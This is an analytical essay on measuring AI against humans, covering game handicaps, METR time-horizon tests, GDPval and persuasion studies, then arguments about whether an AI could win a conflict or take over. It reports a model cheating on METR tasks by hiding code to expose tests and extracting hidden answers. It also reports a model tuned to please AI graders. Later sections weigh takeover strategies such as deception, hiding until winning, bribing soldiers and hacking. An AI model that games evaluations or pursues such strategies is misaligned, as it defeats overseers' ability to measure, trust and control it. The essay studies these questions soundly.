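### Four kinds of restriction

The restrictions in all these games, including chess and Go, fall into four groups.

| What the restriction limits | Example | What it helps isolate | What it distorts |
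|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | AlphaStar's 22 actions in five seconds | Choosing actions well | Rules out plans that need fast execution |
| Information | AlphaStar's camera view | Planning from what a person could see | Adds the separate task of deciding where to look |
| Resources | A missing chess piece | Making good use of limited means | Starts the machine in an unfamiliar position |
| Permitted actions | 17 heroes, or no messages in Diplomacy | Skill with the remaining options | Removes options that may matter most to one side |

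A speed limit can change the task. Choi gives the example of chess, which is mostly about brute-force search when time is unlimited and about writing efficient code when each move gets a microsecond. Generals.io avoids part of this problem because its half-second turns limit people and machines alike. An information limit can also reduce the number of actions left for playing, since AlphaStar had to use some of its 22 actions to move the camera. The effects of speed and information limits therefore can't simply be added together.

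Resources include computing power as well as pieces and troops. AlphaStar played its public games on a single consumer graphics card, but to train each agent, DeepMind ran 16,000 games at once for 44 days. Limiting the hardware during a match doesn't remove the benefit of that training. Limiting the training as well would measure how quickly the machine learns rather than how well it plays.

Restricting a machine's actions is the most direct way to find out where its advantage comes from. If it plays equally well without an option, that option probably wasn't the source of its strength, at least against those opponents. But restrictions can also hide the machine's greatest advantage, which in an open-ended domain may be an action nobody thought to permit.

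Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a human, with similar experiences, emotions and common sense. Relative capability can be measured even without a completely fair contest, by finding the handicap that makes human and machine evenly matched, as in chess and Go.

Nobody looked for AlphaStar's break-even action rate, the limit at which it would score 50% against a particular professional. Vinyals and colleagues varied its action rate only in games between programs. If the break-even rate were 11 actions in five seconds, AlphaStar could match that professional at half its usual limit. The rate would still not measure planning alone, because AlphaStar's remaining actions would be as precise as before.

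## Comparisons on real work and persuasion

Programming and fundraising have no equivalent of removing a chess piece as a handicap, so researchers comparing people with machines need another way to keep the result away from 100%. They can vary the difficulty of the task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, or give people and machines the same budget and compare what they achieve. They can also ask experts to compare the work without knowing who did it, or measure the work's effect, such as how much money it raises, instead of its quality.

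### Human time as a measure of difficulty

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure based on human time. It came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

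1. METR pays professionals to complete each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI system attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's success rate from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

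p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the system completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

This is the Elo formula with tasks as the opponents. When β is 1, doubling a task's length has the same effect as raising an opponent's rating by 120 Elo points. The 50% horizon therefore works like a break-even handicap against a set of tasks, not against the people who provided the times. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean the system is as good as a person at four-hour tasks, or that it works for four hours. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

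A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is also an average, and the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The 16-hour ceiling

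In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at "at least 16 hours". It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test contained few tasks that long. METR (2026) had enlarged the test to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more.

Shorter tasks can't make up for the shortage of long ones. With β at 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon completes 94% of one-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon completes 98%. The difference is more useful on eight-hour tasks, where the figures are 67% and 89%, but the test has few of those tasks and some are variations on each other. METR (2026) counts about 80 families of similar tasks in the whole set. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had already suggested that METR's chart of horizons might soon be obsolete.

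Requiring a higher success rate brings the result back into the range the test can measure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a system that saturates the test at 50% success still has room to improve at 80% or 95%. Like a handicap, the higher threshold makes the test harder for the machine without changing the tasks. But horizons at very high success rates are hard to measure. In the example above, a system with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80% and one of under two and a half minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably.

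### When the system finds another way to pass

METR (2026) found a larger problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often passed by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task did not allow, which METR counts as cheating. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed the tests METR would use to check its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

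The estimated horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, this gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The upper limit of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

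No way of scoring cheating is neutral. Suppose a system attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if evaluators discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the system could not have solved the three tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success credits the system with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

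METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks.

A judge has the same difficulty in any open-ended domain, because an agent with a computer can do things that the test's designers never thought of. Yudkowsky's novice could assume that the chess program wouldn't knock over the board, but METR's staff had to check each run for the equivalent. They use language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which people then review. An exploit that all these checks missed would count as an honest success, so even the lowest figure depends partly on how well people can recognise what the model did.

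METR thinks that the general instructions and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the model's tendency to cheat. A more careful prompt might therefore have changed the measured horizon without changing the model's skill.

### How reliable are the human times?

The difficulty that an hour of human time represents for a machine varies, just as the value of a knight in Elo points does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the machines. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

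The human times also come from few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in these times. METR averages only successful attempts, so if one person finishes a task in four hours and two others fail after eight, the task counts as four hours long. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could mean 7 hours or 37.

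The trend was much more stable than the individual horizons. In every version of the analysis, the time it took horizons to double changed by less than 10%. An error that affects all the human times equally raises or lowers every system's horizon together without changing the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would affect the trend by making the hardest tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional.

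In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues review 115 comparisons between people and AI systems and argue that such comparisons need a clearly defined population, a large enough sample, and conditions as similar as possible for both sides. METR does fairly well on conditions, since its professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample is very small and biased towards METR's peers.

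Fair conditions can also make the task less like ordinary work. METR's professionals start with little or no knowledge of the project, so someone who already knew the code would often be much faster. Witkin notes that the tasks are scored automatically, involve no one else and rarely require careful use of limited resources, and that mistakes seldom carry a penalty. METR acknowledges these differences and has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. The agents also do substantially worse when people assess the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

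### The same measure inside a company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some idea of the size of the difference on real work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October figures, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. The March figures give roughly 50 minutes. Both estimates are crude because each curve uses only two points and crosses 50% near or below the bottom of the measured range. Still, the October estimate is only about a seventh of the 16 hours METR reported for Mythos Preview five months earlier.

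In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But the rough 50% horizons above doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months often estimated from METR's tests. Naam's case is therefore stronger for task length and reliable completion than for the growth rate at 50%.

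The two sets of hours also differ in whose time they count, since METR's are for newcomers to a project and OpenAI's are estimates for its own research work. If a researcher who knows the code needs two hours for a job that would take a newcomer eight, a 2.2-hour horizon at OpenAI corresponds to almost nine hours on METR's scale. That would explain much of the difference but not all of it. Giving both groups the same tasks would show how much, but nobody seems to have done so.

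The kind of work may matter more than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to the October curve, a task would have to become about 40 times longer for the success rate to fall from 79% to 25%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the kind of work if the groups with lower success rates also contain longer tasks. But a single horizon for "research" would hide most of this variation.

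METR tried to address these problems in its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding.

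### Equal budgets

Giving people and machines the same amount of time avoids converting difficulty into hours, but the result can depend on how long they get. METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, has seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, such as making a training program run faster. It compared AI agents of the time with 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

| Total time for each side | Result |
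|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high |

The AI agents found quick improvements but gained little from more time. A judge would have concluded that the machines were much stronger with a two-hour limit, but the opposite with a 32-hour limit. Extra time also helped people in chess odds matches against Leela.

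On RE-Bench, the starting program scores 0 and the designers' own solution scores 1, so "four times as high" means four times the improvement on that scale, not work that is four times as valuable. The 32 hours were also split across separate attempts, and only the best one counted. One expert working for 32 consecutive hours might have achieved considerably more.

METR has since replaced equal time with equal spending. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value below that budget, and people are the better value above it. If people need $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, while an agent quickly achieves 1% and then gets stuck, the expenditure horizon is $2,500. This is another break-even point, and measuring it in money has the advantage of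 including human labour, the agent's running costs and the computing power for experiments.

METR tried the method on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. Six AI models started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

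The human side of this comparison is weak by the standards of Wei and colleagues. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% of improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, but METR calls the figure very uncertain. If the true cost were $5,000, the horizon of the agent that gets stuck at 1% would double to $5,000 with no change in what the agent did. People had also already improved the starting program 77 times, which makes further gains hard to find, so an earlier starting point might have favoured the machines.

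### Blind comparison by experts

Much professional work has no score that a program can calculate, so OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, relies on comparisons by experts. It covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and produced a result for each, such as a document or spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation then judged whether that result or a machine's was better, without knowing which was which.

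At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures can't be converted into rating gaps without separate counts of wins and ties. If GPT-5.4's 83% were all wins, it would have a lead of about 275 Elo points. If it were all ties, which count as half a win each, the model would score 41.5%, a deficit of 60 points.

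Grader error also limits how large a gap the comparison can reveal. In the original tests, two human experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. If each grader picks the better work with the same probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 71% implies q is about 0.82. A machine whose work was always better would win only about 82% of the comparisons if graders kept making mistakes at that rate.

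Experts comparing two reports would make fewer mistakes if one were obviously better, for instance if only the other contained an error. But like the umpire of a wargame, they might undervalue a plan whose benefits they couldn't foresee. GDPval also measures only how often experts prefer the machine's work, not how much better that work is.

Experts reached the opposite verdict in an example from METR's November update. AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, they considered none of them useful. The researchers could have overlooked an unfamiliar idea, but they would have had to make that mistake every time for the designs to be good. It is much more likely that the designs were poor. Running a few of the rejected evaluations would help check the researchers' judgment.

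Using AI models as graders makes comparisons cheaper but gives the machine another way to score well. thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. OpenAI's published charts for the model include results from what appears to be an internal second version of GDPval, but most of the user reactions thezvi collected were negative. People who post reactions are not a representative sample, but they had to use the work rather than just compare it with another version.

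### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion without asking anyone to judge its quality, because they can check whether the other person changes their mind or gives money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used both measures in experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among participants who had chatted to an AI about a neutral topic.

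| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they did well against the AI. Few comparisons between people and machines have given the human side so much help or used so many people. But the debaters had to type, and they might have done better speaking, as they normally do in competition.

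The gap between champion debaters and ordinary online workers also provides a useful unit for measuring the AI's lead. The debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than the workers, and the AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, a somewhat larger lead. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their deficit against the AI in the same experiment fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the improvement in their own results was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

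### A handicap that produced a tie

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human speed and message length. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had sent 294 words almost at once. When the AI's messages were cut to about 55 words and delayed by 92 seconds, its estimated persuasive effect was the same as the coached debaters', with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

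This comes close to the break-even handicap that nobody looked for in StarCraft II. The AI's advantage over these debaters was worth about as much as being able to write five times as many words with no delay. The limit changed length and delay together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Short messages also made it difficult for the AI to follow its basic strategy of providing information, so a system trained to persuade in 50 words might still have won.

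The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The groups, whether of people or AI systems, that made more claims were more persuasive, and after accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and machines. That comparison is only a correlation, but the speed limit gives it some experimental support.

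Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with a change of opinion. A jury of experts who checked every claim might therefore have ranked the persuaders differently. Comparing persuaders by outcome doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of their arguments, but for the same reason it can't show that the winner had the better argument.

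### Donations and what remained months later

In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

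The AI was thus more than three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence because it divides by the canvassers' effect, which is small and uncertain. That effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference stayed the same, the AI would be almost 11 times as effective at the lower end and 2.3 times as effective at the upper end.

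The gap also depended on when the researchers measured it. They contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants made a new decision about donating, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

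## Arguments from handicap games to conflicts outside games

Every comparison so far took place under conditions someone had set, such as the rules of a game, a list of tasks or a chat window. Nobody can test a conflict between humanity and a machine much smarter than any person this way, so people often predict the outcome by analogy with games. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's position to that of an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal quotes him as concluding that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent", which would make the details of the fight irrelevant.

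titotal's reply is that an amateur can beat Stockfish, given an extra queen. At some level of resource imbalance any task becomes too hard, however intelligent the side with fewer resources is. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a view closer to Miles's in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online supplement to the book, accompanies a chapter called "We'd Lose". A review in Lawfare counts the success of an AI takeover among three questions that the book leaves open.

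An observer can often predict the winner without predicting the moves, as Miles says, but we trust a chess champion to win because of games that started level, and a real conflict might not. Suppose people's extra resources are worth 1,500 Elo points. By the Elo formula, they score 95% if the machine's extra skill is worth 1,000 points and 5% if it is worth 2,000. We can't infer from Miles's analogy or titotal's games which advantage would be larger outside chess.

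titotal concedes this. The extra queen amounted to 30% more material, but 30% more soldiers would be far too few, since human generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. Secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. People might have an enormous advantage in resources, however, if they discovered a hostile AI while it still depended on them for electricity and servers.

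Some readers thought the experiment was pointless. One reviewer of titotal's essay wrote that everyone already knows resources can beat intelligence, because that is what people mean when they ask why nobody could just unplug the machine. Another reader replied that Stockfish could have kept winning despite an overwhelming disadvantage, which would have been some evidence for Miles's position.

### Undiscovered options and the cost of error

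Any argument from chess to a real conflict depends on assumptions about how many useful options nobody has found yet and how damaging a mistake is.

A stronger player doesn't need options its opponent hasn't discovered if mistakes do enough damage. Suppose two players know the same ideas, but one makes a serious mistake on 5% of moves and the other on 0.5%. The first gets through 40 moves without a serious mistake 13% of the time, and the second 82% of the time. Where a single mistake can lose the game, the second player will win almost every decisive game.

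Undiscovered options help most when mistakes have minor consequences, because nobody has tried these options before and many will fail. Suppose a machine has ten new plans, each with an independent 20% chance of working. If failure has no consequences, the machine can try them all, and the chance that at least one works is 89%, compared with 20% if people switch it off after its first failure.

### Choosing the rules and the moment

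Kasparov (2017) contrasts chess, which has strict rules and a clear goal, with business, education and investing, which have no such "tidy, deterministic framework". A machine that starts with few resources could therefore refuse the kind of fight it would lose. In the discussion of titotal's essay, one reader lists the obvious alternatives, including making alliances, deceiving people, hiding and gathering resources in secret. A scenario in which the machine fights all the world's armies at once assumes that it plans worse than a person would in its place.

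GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, a small example of a system winning by means the organisers hadn't allowed. This supports the claim that machines will look for such options, but not the claim that a decisive one exists.

People aren't confined to the rules either. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that anyone can get roughly even odds against a chess program by running another copy and playing its moves. The essay therefore compares the intelligence of the best AI with that of people advised by the second-best, and it predicts that rival companies will be only a few months behind. This argument is strong if people can repair the damage from those months, but much weaker if the leading system can find a decisive option before the others catch up. It also requires advisers that are willing to help, which a copy of a hostile machine might not be.

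A machine might also choose when the conflict begins. In an odds game, it starts without a queen and can't delay play until it has made up the disadvantage. titotal's most favourable scenario for humanity depends on early discovery, but several readers objected that an intelligent machine would behave well until it was already winning. Whether humans could detect this deception would itself depend on how their intelligence compared with the machine's.

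Waiting is also risky. If a machine has a 5% chance of being discovered each month, it has a 60% chance of staying hidden for ten months and a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years. Meanwhile, its rivals may improve or its owners may replace it. The objection therefore holds only if the machine gains strength quickly or almost never makes a revealing mistake.

### Speed and divided opponents

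A fast chess program still has to wait for its opponent to move. Real life isn't turn-based, and one of titotal's readers suggested that a much faster machine could make 1,000 moves for each one a human makes. This would certainly matter in computer hacking, where many actions take a fraction of a second.

The machine's advantage is smaller when it has to wait for the physical world. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 20 spent thinking and 80 waiting for experiments. Thinking 1,000 times faster would still leave it taking just over 80 days. If the project instead needed 99 days of thinking and one of waiting, the same speedup would cut it to about 1.1 days. Understanding AI argues that many important problems resemble the first project, because even the smartest people are regularly surprised by experimental results. A machine that makes fewer wrong guesses would need fewer experiments,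 but it could seldom do without them.

Chess also gives the weaker player complete control of their pieces. One reader of titotal's essay described humanity as "a collection of exploitable agents". A government can use its army only as long as soldiers obey orders, and a machine could try to persuade, bribe or mislead some of them. The persuasion experiments didn't test whether a machine could turn people against their own side, and the effects they found mostly faded within months.

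Readers also disagreed about how easily institutions break. One cited Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's scheme to forge British banknotes, and argued that a more ruthless version could have destroyed confidence in money. Another answered that governments could have used tax and bank records to restore people's balances and then issued more secure banknotes. They differ on whether people can notice an attack on an institution and change the rules in time to prevent lasting damage.

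In the discussion of *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, a reader suggested that people with AI advisers would beat an equally capable AI acting alone, because others would trust the people more. An agent with few resources needs allies, so distrust could seriously handicap a machine that people know to be hostile. The handicap would be smaller if people didn't know the machine was hostile.

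### An engine built for the wrong contest

Stockfish was a poor stand-in for a hostile machine because it chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. One of titotal's readers compared it to an AI that designs a weapon but never sends the plans to a laboratory, because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and would see the danger. Several readers predicted that an engine trained to exploit human mistakes would do much better, and the Leela odds networks later did.

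Another reader, who had given titotal a 1% chance at queen odds, objected that titotal changed strategy to suit the extra queen, whereas nobody had trained Stockfish for positions like these. If titotal's flexibility contributed to the wins, beating a machine as strong as Stockfish but more adaptable would take even more material.

Both objections mean that titotal's result underestimates the resources people would need. They don't refute the claim that some amount is enough, because players strong enough to use an extra queen well can still beat the Leela programs.

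### Information and control

A plan can also fail because the necessary information isn't available. One of titotal's readers gave the example of an AI that needs to know where all the world's nuclear submarines are. If a submarine is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 areas, even the best possible reasoner has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right as anyone else. To do better, the machine must get more evidence, perhaps by persuading someone who knows the location to reveal it.

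Yudkowsky has made a much bolder claim about how far a little evidence can go. A reader of Understanding AI quotes his 2008 statement that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering General Relativity by the third frame, by which he meant only that it would be one hypothesis among others. Even if he is right, this applies to laws that hold everywhere, not to particular facts such as where a submarine is.

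Good predictions are also useless to an agent that can't act on them. Understanding AI notes that the physicists who developed the atomic bomb and the mathematicians who broke German codes needed a government's resources, and that power stayed with Roosevelt and Churchill. This is good evidence that people need resources to carry out their ideas, but it says little about a struggle for power, because those scientists were working for their governments, not trying to replace them. The difference in intelligence between them and their leaders may also have been tiny compared with the one Miles had in mind.

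### Does long-range planning pay?

Even a machine with plenty of information and resources might gain little from planning far ahead. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that superior information processing helps less as plans get longer. In their view, the outcome depends on so many people and events that sophisticated forecasts eventually become no better than simple rules.

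Weather shows how this can happen. Suppose that a forecast's error doubles every d days. The forecast stays useful for

d × log₂(E/e)

days, where e is the initial error and E is the largest error anyone can tolerate. If d is two days and E is 1,000 times e, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends this only to 40.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Writing software, designing a bridge and winning a chess game are all short-term goals. A long-term strategy, such as a company's plan for the next decade, can't be judged with confidence until somebody has carried it out. They expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by short-term AI systems, rather than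 unaided people.

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's cognitive scores from army entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

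These scores are weak evidence, because people selected for several abilities will average lower on each one than people selected for that ability alone. If success depends equally on ten independent traits, including intelligence, and companies choose people in the top 0.1% on the total, those people will average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each trait. A reader of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* pointed out that the data also can't show what would happen far beyond the human range.

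In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The results they rely on concern systems that settle into a stable long-run pattern, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing. A small advantage in growth can accumulate even if nobody can forecast any particular year. If two firms start at the same size and one grows 10% a year while the other grows 7%, the first will be 2.3 times as large after 30 years.

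Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which simple rules capture best, and a chaotic part, whose noise affects complex rules more. If so, people could follow the same simple rules as the machine. Another reader restated this as the claim that humans are already close to the best possible performance at long-term strategy. That claim assumes few good strategies remain undiscovered, a strong assumption that the essay doesn't establish.

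A commenter on Barak and Edelman's blog added that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage. But having one good strategy among 1,000 doesn't help an agent that can't tell which one is good, and testing a ten-year strategy may take ten years. The argument is much more convincing if the AI can abandon bad strategies early without being detected.

The machine might not need long plans. One reader suggested that it would use short ones where it has a clear advantage, such as hacking into as many computers as possible. Barak accepts that hacking is a well-defined, short-term task, and he and Edelman expect AI to help people build much more secure systems. Their case against a takeover then depends less on chaos than on whether defenders' tools improve as fast as attackers', which we can't learn from chess or weather forecasts.

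Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about manipulation, arguing that an adult's intelligence doesn't help much in getting a bone from a dog. A reader replied that people are much better at this than other dogs, because they can distract the dog or offer it something better. The later persuasion experiments support the reader's view for short conversations. METR's tests don't settle the argument about long-range planning, because their tasks last hours or days and have checkable results.

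### Did chess engines discover anything new?

*What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses chess to estimate how many options people have missed. ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, which is good at one kind of task, and AGI is artificial general intelligence. The essay notes that AlphaZero learned without any human games, yet rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years. Experts can understand most of its moves. AlphaZero's main lessons for human players were to advance the pawn on the king's-side edge a little more often and to be less afraid of sacrificing pawns to restrict the opponent.

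According to the essay, a superintelligence would mostly do what people do, but better. If asked to improve paperclip production, it would probably recommend good equipment, cheap metal and factories near their energy supply. To design a fusion power plant, it would start from known methods and choose useful experiments.

This is reasonable evidence that centuries of play had uncovered most of the main ideas in chess. But AlphaZero was far stronger than any person while using mostly familiar ideas, so this isn't evidence that the gap is small. If mistakes do as much damage in a conflict as they do in chess, a machine could also win there with mostly familiar ideas. AlphaZero also had some ideas that people had missed, as the teaching experiment with grandmasters showed.

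Yudkowsky replied that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in more complicated and less familiar domains. Nobody can beat a simple program at noughts and crosses, but modern Russia could easily use its tanks to conquer the 11th-century world. He placed chess between these examples, though much closer to noughts and crosses. Another reader objected that Russia would bring its whole economy and arsenal as well as its knowledge, and that it is much less clear that 200 people who arrived with only modern knowledge would win. The reader also thought that extra intelligence might bring less benefit in complicated domains.

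Go gives Yudkowsky's argument some support. Programs changed how people open the game, notably by invading corners much earlier than players had thought wise, and professionals adopted the idea. One reader therefore suggested extrapolating from noughts and crosses to chess, then to Go, and on to real life. The trend is suggestive, but three games with fixed rules can't show how far it continues. Domains also differ in how well people have explored them, so paperclip manufacturing may have few large improvements left, while biology may have many.

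### From a break-even handicap to a real conflict

Handicap games show that the extra resources needed to offset a given gap in skill depend on how well the weaker side uses them, how long it has to think and how well each side understands the other. There is no reason to expect these factors to stop mattering in a real conflict, where others that no game has revealed may also matter.

Converting a handicap into another unit is unreliable even within chess. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* assumed that AlphaZero's rating was about 3500 and that a pawn was worth about 200 points. It estimated that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, a level at which it should lose easily to a grandmaster. However, a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with the Leela queen-odds program in blitz, which is 900 points above that estimate. The estimate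 did not account for the program's special training or the speed of the games.

A conversion from chess to war would be far less reliable. Nobody knows how many soldiers, servers or months of warning would correspond to a queen. Finding the break-even handicap also requires many games against the same kind of opponent with different handicaps, and humanity couldn't repeat a real war to try different ones.

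Better experiments could still narrow the dispute. Some of titotal's readers wanted similar tests in StarCraft, where players act in real time and can't see everything. Testing a machine trained to start with fewer workers than its opponent would show how much speed and hidden information change the break-even handicap. But the game wouldn't let the machine bribe the opponent's soldiers or delay the match, as it might in a real conflict.

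The reviewer who questioned the value of titotal's experiment instead recommended research on AI control, which studies how people can use an AI system safely even if it is trying to get around their safeguards. Researchers can vary those safeguards as organisers vary a handicap, and measure how often the system gets around them. This contest is much closer to the one Miles described, although a rate measured with one system and one set of safeguards might not hold for a stronger system.
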